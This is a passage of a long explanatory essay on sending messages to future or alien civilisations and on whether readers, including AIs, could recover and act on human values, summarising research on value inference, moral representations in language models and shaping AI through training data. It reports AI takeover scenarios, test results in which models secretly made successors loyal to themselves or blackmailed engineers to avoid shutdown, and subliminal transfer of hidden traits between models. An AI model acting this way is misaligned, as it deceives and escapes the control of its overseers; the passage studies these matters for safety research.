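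The estimate depends most on the assumed gain of one percentage point. If the message were certain to reach a civilisation as valuable as ours, the first four factors would each equal one, and the result would still be only 1/100, three times the original figure. But the gain could easily be ten times smaller than Christiano assumed, and there is no historical case from which to estimate it.

Sending a message could even do more harm than good. Christiano thought technology would be easier to communicate than philosophy, and Wiblin gave the example of a picture of a steam engine. A reader who understood only the easy parts would learn the engineering but miss the advice on how to avoid killing everyone, and might then reach dangerous technologies sooner.

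To make the message readable, Christiano suggested including a lexicon of perhaps 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempts at a definition. Since storage is cheap, the writers could include many ways of building a shared language. The readers would live on the same planet as the writers and would have good reason to spend decades on the problem.

Christiano expected the landmark to cost the most. Over hundreds of millions of years, erosion and shifting ground destroy or bury almost anything on the surface. One suggestion was to place the message at a large magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a new civilisation would probably notice early. Another was to bury copies at thousands of sites, each with a map of the others. After talking to people about such options, he thought $100 million was a more realistic cost than $10 million. Using that higher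 cost and the cautious values, the project would be nearly 60 times less cost-effective than he first calculated. He also thought any way of working directly on the risk from AI would probably be better.

### Storing data on the Moon

In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) expect a new civilisation about 10,000 years after a global catastrophe if some humans survive, or about 100 million years after it if another species has to evolve. Underground stores on Earth would do for the shorter period, but they prefer the Moon for the longer one because tiny meteorites wear away less than half a millimetre of its surface in a million years.

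Larger impacts are a greater threat. On average, a one-kilogram meteorite should hit any given 10-metre square once in 25 million years, or about four times before the readers arrive. Turchin and Denkenberger think a small capsule buried several metres down would probably survive this. Digital data could go almost anywhere on the Moon, but human DNA and tissue would have to stay below about −196°C, which limits them to permanently shadowed craters near the poles.

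They want the DNA there because they hope the next civilisation will bring humans back. It would get our scientific knowledge and a record of how we died out. In return, it would recreate people and use recordings of human life and child-rearing to restore the culture. Nothing would enforce this bargain, and they acknowledge that the readers could use the data and leave us extinct.

The readers also have to find the store early enough for its warnings to help. Turchin and Denkenberger would mark it with a pattern of craters. A one-ton projectile makes a crater up to ten metres wide, which is too small to see from Earth, so the readers would probably discover the pattern only after they had spacecraft. Humans had nuclear weapons before spacecraft, so a warning about such weapons could come too late. To be visible from Earth through a telescope with a one-metre mirror, a kind that existed by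 the early twentieth century, each crater would have to be about 500 metres across. Making one would take a nuclear explosion or a projectile of many thousand tons.

The cheapest option is to add a 20-gram disk to a lander that is already going, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A dedicated lander with a drill could cost $1 billion. The disk might last, but without a visible marker it would mainly help readers who had already survived most of the dangers it described.

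### Warning other civilisations about AI

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online essay, proposes that humans, while they still control the transmitters, warn other civilisations not to run or build anything from Earth until they have checked who sent it. Its premise is that a superintelligent AI with goals hostile to ours might take over the Earth and then spread by radio, which is faster than any ship. The AI would transmit a program that copied it onto the computers of whoever ran the program.

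The essay claims that sending a warning would benefit humans too. The warning would slow the AI's expansion, which should make a takeover slightly less attractive to it. The message could also include a request that recipients treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and the text might enter the AI's own training data. The essay acknowledges two risks. Recipients might distrust later, friendly messages from Earth, and a campaign for something so strange could damage the reputation of AI safety research.

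Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- *Timing.* A civilisation too primitive to receive radio can't hear the warning, and one much more advanced than ours has probably dealt with AI already. Only those in between, perhaps for a couple of centuries, would benefit.
- *Giving them the idea.* Recipients who had never thought of building an artificial mind might start.
- *Exposure.* A strong directed signal carries the usual risks of METI.
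- *Legibility.* The essay suggests using CosmicOS, but one commenter asked whether anyone had tested it on physicists who had never seen it.

On timing, a defender used the example of the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If an AI sent ships there at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, which leaves time to prepare. At 99 per cent, they would arrive 25,000 years after it. Either delay is short compared with the time an AI could spend using a galaxy, so it seems unlikely to deter one from taking over the Earth.

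By the method of Sheikh and colleagues, a receiver in Andromeda would need a collecting area of about 8.6 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Brazil, to pick up a message sent at Arecibo's power and ten bits per second. A slower message would need a smaller one.

CosmicOS creates a further problem because its readers check their understanding by running the message. If a warning were written in CosmicOS, they would be running code from Earth to learn that they should never do so. A picture or a plain list of statements would avoid this contradiction, but an idea like "hostile program" would be harder to express in either form.

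A related essay, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, proposes sending aliens everything humans know about giving AI the right goals, along with a threat to fight any AI that doesn't share its creators' values. The author chose the creators' values rather than human ones partly because we couldn't explain ours at such a distance. The author also concedes that there is no workable way to encode or transmit the message.

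### Questions to answer before sending

1. *Could the intended reader decode the message, or only detect it?* The sender should calculate both ranges. If the target lies between them, the transmission will reveal the sender without telling the reader anything else.
2. *What would the reader learn that it couldn't observe for itself?* Each disclosure should have a purpose that outweighs its possible use to an enemy.
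3. *What would a reader do after understanding only the easiest parts?* If the answer is worse than if it had found nothing, the sender should remove those parts or not send the message.
4. *Can the sender correct a mistake?* People can dig up a capsule or replace a disk while they are still around. They can stop repeating a signal, but they can't change the copies already on their way.
5. *Who would suffer if it went wrong, and have they had a chance to object?* A civilisation that doesn't exist yet can't be consulted, but people alive today can.
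6. *What else could the money do?* A METI project should do better than a search for other people's signals, and a message to our successors should do better than trying to prevent our extinction.

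## Whether a reader could recover human values from a message

A civilisation that dug up a message like Christiano's might want to know what its senders valued as well as what they knew. It could learn this without sharing their values, just as a historian can explain what mattered to the Aztecs without wanting to live like them.

To understand the sentence "Ada was wrong to harm Ben", a reader must discover which events "harm" covers and realise that "wrong" expresses disapproval, unlike a plain description such as "quick". To use the message as advice, the reader must also be able to judge cases it never mentions, such as whether anyone can harm a computer program. A reader could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, it might sort every human act into the same two groups as the senders did and still believe that the senders admired cruelty.

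### Swapping good and bad

Suppose a reader has decoded every word of a small corpus except VEL, which means "good", and NAR, which means "bad":

- Feeding a hungry child is VEL.
- Breaking a promise is NAR.
- Stealing bread is NAR.
- No act is both VEL and NAR.

If the reader swaps the two meanings, the corpus describes people who admire theft and deplore feeding children. Nothing in the four sentences contradicts that reading, and a thousand more of the same kind wouldn't either, because the corpus has an exact symmetry, like the one with the compass points.

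To expose the swap, the sender has to connect the two words to something else:

| Added sentence | With the meanings swapped | What the reader must know to reject the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing is NAR, so we ZUL thieves. | Stealing is good, so we punish thieves. | That ZUL means "punish" |
| Ada decided her plan was NAR and dropped it. | Ada decided her plan was good and dropped it. | That people tend to do what they approve of |
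| The harvest was NAR and many people starved. | The harvest was good and many people starved. | That people don't want to starve |

A reader that doesn't know the word ZUL can take it to mean "reward" and keep the swapped meanings. It can reverse a whole family of words together in this way, including "thank" and "blame" or "hope" and "fear". The reversal fails only where one of these words is tied to a fact that the reader can interpret independently, such as somebody abandoning a plan.

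A few such facts can provide strong evidence for the correct reading. Suppose the reader assumes that people carry out 80 per cent of the plans they approve of and 20 per cent of those they disapprove of. Each report like the one about Ada's plan then multiplies the odds of the correct reading over the swapped one by four. If two reports out of ten go the other way, the ten together still favour the correct reading by 4⁶, or about 4,000 to one. But a reader who thought the senders were just as likely to be people who usually do what they disapprove of would learn nothing about which reading is correct, however many reports it received.

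English speakers also use the two words differently. "How good was the film?" is a neutral question, while "How bad was the film?" suggests that it was bad. A reader with a large corpus would notice this difference between VEL and NAR, but to tell which is which, it would have to know that English speakers use the favourable word for neutral questions.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports another asymmetry. People consider killing a more typical harm than slapping, and the researchers tested whether 23 language models likewise placed acts closer to the centre of a moral category when people rated them as more typical. The models did this better for vices than for the opposing virtues in 95.7 per cent of comparisons. Perhaps people write about degrees of wrongdoing in more detail than degrees of kindness. Again,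 the asymmetry would help only a reader who already knew this about humans.

Explicit statements of values, such as lists of virtues and moral codes, are the least useful texts for recovering human values. Diaries, court records and accounts of famines are better because they show what people did and what happened to them. Even Freudenthal's dialogues of approval contain a clue of this kind, since Hb tries again after hearing Mal and stops after hearing Ben.

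### Why behaviour can't reveal goals by itself

Much of this depends on the assumption that people tend to do what they approve of, which no amount of observation can confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person as a reward function, *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer *p* and *R* from it.

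Any goal at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour anyway. For example, suppose Ada eats fresh bread and leaves mouldy bread, except when she is tired, when she eats both. All five of these pairs predict exactly that:

| Goal | Planner | What it implies about eating mouldy bread when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh bread scores 1, mouldy bread −1, eating nothing 0 | Picks the best action, but mistakes mouldy bread for fresh when tired | A mistake |
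| Everything scores 0 | Follows a fixed list of what Ada does | Neither good nor bad for her |
| Whatever Ada does scores 1, anything else 0 | Picks the highest score | Exactly what she wanted |
| Whatever Ada does scores −1, anything else 0 | Picks the lowest score | A failure, like everything else she does |
| Fresh bread scores −1, mouldy bread 1, eating nothing 0 | Reverses the scores, then acts like the planner in the top row | The only time she gets what she wants |

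Most people would choose the top row and expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program. Any pair that fits also yields the behaviour, since one only has to apply the planner to the goal. From the behaviour, a few short instructions produce each of the three pairs in the middle of the table. If *c* is the length of those few instructions, then for each of the three:

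*K(middle pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + c ≤ K(any pair that fits) + 2c*

So no explanation can be much simpler than the three in the middle. The reversed pair in the bottom row is another form of the sign swap. It differs from the top row only by two minus signs, one in the goal and one in the planner, so it is almost exactly as simple.

The proof assumes a programming language in which such instructions are short. One could invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-symbol name, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a real person is much more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, for instance. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for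 chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. Even if this argument failed, the reversed pair would remain as good as the sensible one.

An observer who guesses a person's goals wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if the person could have any goal, then whatever the observer does to help, the result would fall short for some goal by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

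### What stated judgments add

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Such beliefs can't come from observation alone.

In the bread example, two assumptions are enough to single out the top row. The first is that Ada wants something and acts on it when she is rested. This rules out every row except the top one and the one in which she wants whatever she does. Suppose she then says in the morning that eating the mouldy bread was a mistake. If the reader also assumes that she means it, only the top row remains.

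The sender can't just write these assumptions into the message, because speaking is also behaviour that the reader has to interpret. A reader who assumes that Ada wants whatever she does can also explain her remark in the morning as something she wanted to say.

Still, the theorem is a bigger problem for someone watching humans through a telescope than for someone reading their message. To learn the word "equals", the reader had to assume that the sender's equations were true. To keep the reversed explanation of Ada, it would have to suppose that the sender is honest about sums and the boiling point of water but consistently misreports what people want. By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, this exception adds only a few bits to the explanation, so a preference for simpler explanations hardly counts against it. But a reader that has trusted the sender about everything else has no particular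 reason to make the exception.

Stated reasons can also reveal a goal that an action alone leaves unclear. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence may have convinced her that he has them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet. If Alice wrote in her diary that she had played on because Bob probably had nothing, a reader who trusted the diary would know that she wanted the money.

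An observer could also tell the two goals apart by examining Alice's thought process directly, but only if they knew which part of it represented her cards and which part represented Bob. Adding brain scans to a message would therefore create another decoding problem.

### Concepts in a different picture of the world

An honest statement helps only if the reader can tell what it is about. People care about homes, friends, promises and the like, but a mind could predict the world accurately without having these concepts. It might track every particle in a burning house without having a variable for "home". *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this as a problem for any AI that tries to learn human values. Because people express their values in high-level concepts, the AI must be able to represent those concepts in its own model of the world.

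John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has developed the main reply, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself makes some summaries so useful that very different minds will adopt them. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of this research, he gives the example of a gas in a box. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so their starting positions soon become almost useless for predicting what they will do. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which stay fixed, remain useful. Wentworth argues that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

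Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned the idea into a theorem. Two minds make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but may explain them with different concepts. Each mind's concept has to account for everything that links the two parts. For the first mind's concept, Λ, this condition is called mediation:

*P(x₁ and x₂, given Λ) = P(x₁, given Λ) × P(x₂, given Λ)*

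A further condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Writing *H* for the uncertainty that remains, in bits:

*H(Λ, given x₁) = H(Λ, given x₂) = 0*

A concept that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If the first mind uses a natural latent Λ, the second mind's concept always contains enough information to work out Λ, because it has to contain everything the two parts share, including Λ. No other kind of concept has this guarantee, because the second mind might use *x*₁ or *x*₂ itself as its concept, so the first mind's concept has to be recoverable from each of them.

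The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions, because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas and it explains what separate portions have in common. The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias that someone flips in two batches of 1,000. One mind thinks in terms of the exact bias, and another only asks whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer, compared with one bit for a 50/50 guess.

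### How far this gets with "harm"

A broken leg fits the theory fairly well. An X-ray shows it, the patient's limp suggests it, and the fracture explains why the two occur together. An insult is harder to fit, because the same words can be friendly in one family and unforgivable in another. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether they hurt anyone. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem gives no guarantee when they don't.

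The theorem also requires both minds to make the same predictions about the same things, but a reader at another star has never observed a human and can only compare parts of the message. A sender could try to make values a natural latent of the message itself by including texts, such as court records and family letters, that each reveal the same values but have little else in common.

Even then, the sign swap would remain. The guarantee concerns information, and a thermometer with its scale upside down carries the same information as a normal one. A mind that separated good acts from bad ones exactly right could still have the labels reversed. Natural latents could therefore help a reader work out what "harm" refers to, but not that humans are against it.

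As evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before hearing the word. Researchers have also found human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks and successfully merged parts of separate networks. All this evidence comes from humans and from machines that humans built, mostly using human data.

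Some critics accept the example of the gas but doubt that it extends to concepts like love and humour, which may depend on how a human mind works. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are. Others object that the definition leaves out some of the most widely shared concepts, such as number. Nobody can tell by examining one of three objects that there are three, yet designers of messages count on their readers knowing the number three. The theorem identifies concepts that are guaranteed to translate, but many others may translate too. Wentworth also lists large gaps in the theory, which describes what information minds should share but not how they would represent it.

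A more basic objection is that value words may not describe the world at all. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that neural networks share some structure but denies that this structure must come from an objective reality. It notes that many theorists think this about words like "good" and "ought". If they are right, a mind could understand everything about a theft without learning that it was wrong, because wrongness would not be a fact about the theft. But humans' disapproval of theft is still a fact about humans, and a reader could learn it from a message about them. The reader would have to study the senders as well as the acts they judged.

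### Purposes that depend on history

Wolfram doubts that a sender can convey purposes without a lot of context. Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who saw a regular hexagon drawn in sand would have to suppose that a rational being had made it. Wolfram replies that wind can form hexagons in sand and that a huge hexagonal storm surrounds Saturn's north pole. He then imagines a civilisation moving planets into an equilateral triangle to prove that it has a purpose, but some asteroids already form such a triangle with Jupiter and the Sun. He concludes that no arrangement would prove a purpose, because one can describe any physical system as pursuing some goal.

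According to Wolfram, people judge that an action has a purpose if they can tell a story about it that makes sense in their culture. He asks how anyone could explain walking on a treadmill to the people who built the stone structures at Caral, in Peru, more than 4,000 years ago. Human goals come from the details of our biology and history, and he thinks there is no general shortcut for predicting how a history will unfold. The reader can't deduce our goals from a few principles, so the sender has to describe the history.

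The treadmill shows how much a sender would have to include, but it also suggests that the task is finite. The builders of Caral knew about hunger, tiredness and illness. Someone could tell them that machines now do most heavy work, that food is plentiful, and that people who sit all day become weak and ill. They might still find the treadmill ridiculous, but they would know what it was for. A reader without a body would need a much longer explanation.

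Wolfram argues that intelligences built from different parts of the physical world could describe it in irreducibly different ways. A mind that lived in a fluid might have words for kinds of swirl that we have never noticed and none for solid objects. Although this seems to contradict Wentworth, they may both be right about different concepts. A mind in a fluid would probably find temperature useful, but it would have little use for "table", and the things people value are often more like tables than like temperature. To convey such concepts, Wolfram suggests showing many examples instead of a definition, though he expects this to work less well for verbs than for nouns.

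### How language models represent morality

In 2018, Wolfram described neural networks as our emerging example of alien intelligence, and expected them to make distinctions quite unlike ours. Researchers have since examined how language models represent moral distinctions. They mostly use Moral Foundations Theory. In this theory, moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, each with a virtue and an opposing vice. The usual five are care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation.

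*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models from four families. The researchers used short scenarios to find a direction in each model's internal representations for each of five moral concerns, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, the directions separated posts about each concern from the other posts, though often only modestly. Later training to follow instructions affected models differently, making care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model.

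The directions were not always consistent within a model. In the smaller Llama model, moral posts fell on the wrong side of the baseline in 33 per cent of layers before instruction tuning and 4 per cent afterwards. This baseline came from breaches of ordinary social conventions, so the reversals were failures to distinguish moral matters from matters of custom rather than good from bad.

Li and colleagues tested good against bad more directly. For each of their 23 models, they averaged the representations of the most typical acts of care and the most typical acts of harm, and did the same for the other pairs. They then compared the two averages on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions):

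| Pair | Average similarity | Models in which the pair overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

Yu and colleagues describe the models as matching human judgments, while Li and colleagues find the match weak. They probably disagree largely because they measured different things. Yu's team tested whether a model could identify which concern a text was about, and authority was the easiest to identify. Li's team tested whether a model separated the two sides of a concern, and respect for authority and defiance of it were the hardest to separate. For authority and care, the models were better at representing the subject of a moral judgment than its verdict. A model can still distinguish the two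 sides when its internal representations of them overlap. When Li and colleagues trained four models to give the same verdicts as people, the models' accuracy rose to between 69 and 78 per cent, while the arrangement of their internal representations hardly changed.

A reader that tries to match its own concepts with the senders', as vec2vec matches embeddings, may struggle to tell "good" from "bad". The two words appear in similar contexts, so they tend to be near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found that networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and this is the least useful kind of agreement for telling two neighbours apart.

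*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the concerns relate to one another in three models from one laboratory, adding liberty as a sixth. The directions for the six concerns were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Moral psychologists expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The paper found no sign of these groups, though its test was too small to rule them out, and concluded that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the training text.

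None of the three studies tried to translate moral concepts from one model to another without matched examples, and all the models learned from human writing. The results suggest that a reader trained on our texts would recognise what our moral arguments are about, but they can't show whether a mind that had never read any of our texts would do the same.

### Cases the message never mentions

Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns explained less than half of how the models represented each dilemma. If human values are like this, a reader that understood care and authority separately still wouldn't know what people think when the two conflict.

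Even a single value is hard to extend to new cases because, as with the words of Lincos, any set of examples fits more than one general rule. For example, "harm is wrong until the year 3000" fits every judgment in a message sent today, though most readers would reject it as needlessly complicated. A sender should worry more about reasonable rules that fit the same examples but give different answers in new cases.

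Suppose the sender writes that it is wrong to kick a child or a dog but fine to kick a stone. The reader might conclude that it is wrong to kick anything that can suffer, or that it is wrong to kick anything alive. Both rules are simple and fit all three cases, but they give different answers for trees and for a machine that can suffer. The sender can add that kicking a tree is fine, which eliminates the second rule, but there will always be another case the sender didn't think of. Adding "because it hurts them" to the first two judgments helps more, because the reader then knows what to look for in cases that neither of them has met.

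### What to put in the message

A sender should therefore include far more than a list of principles. One short entry might read:

*A doctor told a dying man that he would recover. His wife said this was good, because it spared him from fear. His son said it was bad, because the man had wanted to make a will. The doctor came to agree with the son, and told her next patient the truth.*

The case connects "good" and "bad" to events the reader can understand, and the reasons narrow down the rules that might explain the verdicts. The wife and son disagree, but neither denies that fear is bad or that the man's wishes matter, so the reader learns something about what they share. The doctor's change of mind rules out the idea that people want whatever they do. It is also evidence against the sign swap, because she changed what she did as well.

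When humans disagree about whether an act is good, the entry should name who holds each view. Otherwise, a reader would find the same act called both good and bad, and might suspect a mistake in its own decoding. Leaving out the disagreement would be worse, because the reader would think humans had settled the matter.

The early entries should be about bodies and survival, where the reader is most likely to share some knowledge with the sender. A reader is unlikely to misunderstand someone who snatches a hand out of a fire and calls the burn bad. Later entries can cover promises, insults and treadmills, and should come from many separate sources so that the reader can see which judgments recur.

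The message should also include records of large moral corrections. People once defended slavery and later abolished it, and their arguments show how humans extend their values to people they had excluded. If the senders arrange such records by date, the reader can stop partway, predict what people would conclude next, and compare the prediction with what they did conclude. This lets the reader test its understanding of human values on past cases, even though it can't ask the senders about new ones.

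## Whether a reader that understood human values would act on them

A reader that could predict each step towards the abolition of slavery would understand human values well, but might not want to free anyone. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the standard reply to people who expect a very smart AI to understand our values better than we do: "yes it will, but it will probably not care". Another commenter points out that this understanding would help an AI hurt people as well as make them happy.

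### Intelligence without our goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would help the AI find better ways to make them. The AI would also have a reason to keep its goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

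The main objection comes from philosophers who believe in objective moral truths. They argue that if cruelty really is wrong, and if fully grasping this gives anyone a motive to avoid it, a sufficiently intelligent mind should end up behaving well whatever goal it started with. Bostrom replies that a mind could be extremely good at planning yet lack whatever would make it respond to moral truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to avoid pain on the other six days.

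Bostrom's reply is convincing about which minds are possible, but it doesn't show which are likely. Builders don't pick goals at random, and a system trained on human writing may absorb some human aims along with the language. A sender therefore has to consider how the reader got its goals and whether the message could help shape them.

### Three routes into an artificial mind

A text can affect what an artificial mind does by helping to form it, by informing it, or by bargaining with it. Each route depends on something the sender can't control:

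| The text serves as | Effect on the mind | What the building process has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shapes its habits and goals as they form | A learning system that takes in the text, and no later training that undoes the effect |
| Evidence | Tells a finished mind what humans want | A goal that already refers to what humans want |
| An argument or offer | Gives a finished mind a reason to spare humans | Goals that sparing humans could serve, and a habit of acting on reasons |

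One advantage of using training data as a one-way message is that the builders of a learning system don't have to decode it. They could train the system on an undeciphered corpus, and it would learn the language and the behaviour in the corpus together.

### Text as training data

In *Writing For The AIs*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether a good argument for atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He expects not, because companies will train their AIs to be neutral about religion whatever the AIs have read. Without that training, he thinks an AI that averaged everything it had read would give his essay almost no weight among millennia of writing, while a superintelligence that thought the question through for itself would get far beyond it. He could therefore influence only an AI that was open to persuasion by a good essay but unable to write a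 better one itself.

Experiments suggest that the first of these worries is less serious if the sender can supply enough text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on at least 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, including news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

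The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or secretly to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
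|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters more because it shows that the good examples also affected choices the documents hadn't described. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues note that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it, while a model that has read nothing about such choices may not recognise the danger.

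The difference persisted after further training as a chatbot. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after this training, so bad examples don't always do lasting harm.

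These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers may reflect the role they were playing more than their goals. The models had learned how an "AI assistant" behaves and were told that they were one. An artificial mind built elsewhere might not see itself as the same kind of thing as the AIs in our stories. It could then learn from the stories without becoming more like those AIs.

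Larger models show similar effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with fictional dilemmas in which AI models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained its model Claude on stories about a well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should behave. According to the paper, this training can reduce such misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

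*Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models given the same later training can end up with different values if the documents they were trained on earlier gave different reasons for the same behaviour. This supports the advice to tell readers that kicking a dog is wrong and explain why.

### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects are easy to undo. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter, which favours crews that have had less work, and another on text about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. They then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

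In cases where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The examples fit both motives, so the documents had determined which one each model acted on. But when 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

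In conversation, the first model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Either way, even a sender who could ask the reader whether it agreed with the message would learn little about how it would act.

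Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Reading the documents raised one model's rate of following these rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and another's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues also cite evidence that models can learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, which is a problem for a sender who wants to convey a long list of prohibitions.

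They acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods, but the companies' own results are also mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

The sender of a one-way message cannot influence any later training. Builders who wanted a mind that won wars or made money would train it on far more than 164 examples that conflicted with the message.

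### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated training data. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the lists. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

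Cloud's team gave a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change *d* in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Let *J* record how much each output changes with each parameter when the model is writing numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. In the simplest case, a training step on those outputs moves the student's parameters in the direction *JᵀJd*, and the overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is:

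*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0*

The overlap can't be negative, so training on the lists never pushes the student away from the teacher, even though the lists have nothing to do with owls. This guarantee doesn't apply to two models with different starting points, because they have different versions of *J*.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student learns a vector close to the teacher's. They argue that subliminal learning fails between different models because each represents the same trait differently.

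A learned preference can also fail to affect answers within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used number lists to train a student model to prefer wolves. It named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. When they removed the standard opening instructions that had accompanied the lists, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

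However, a shared starting point turns out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and compared the students with controls that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students:

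| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students also got worse at language. Even the unrelated models had all learned from human text and split it into similar tokens, which a reader of unknown origin might not do.

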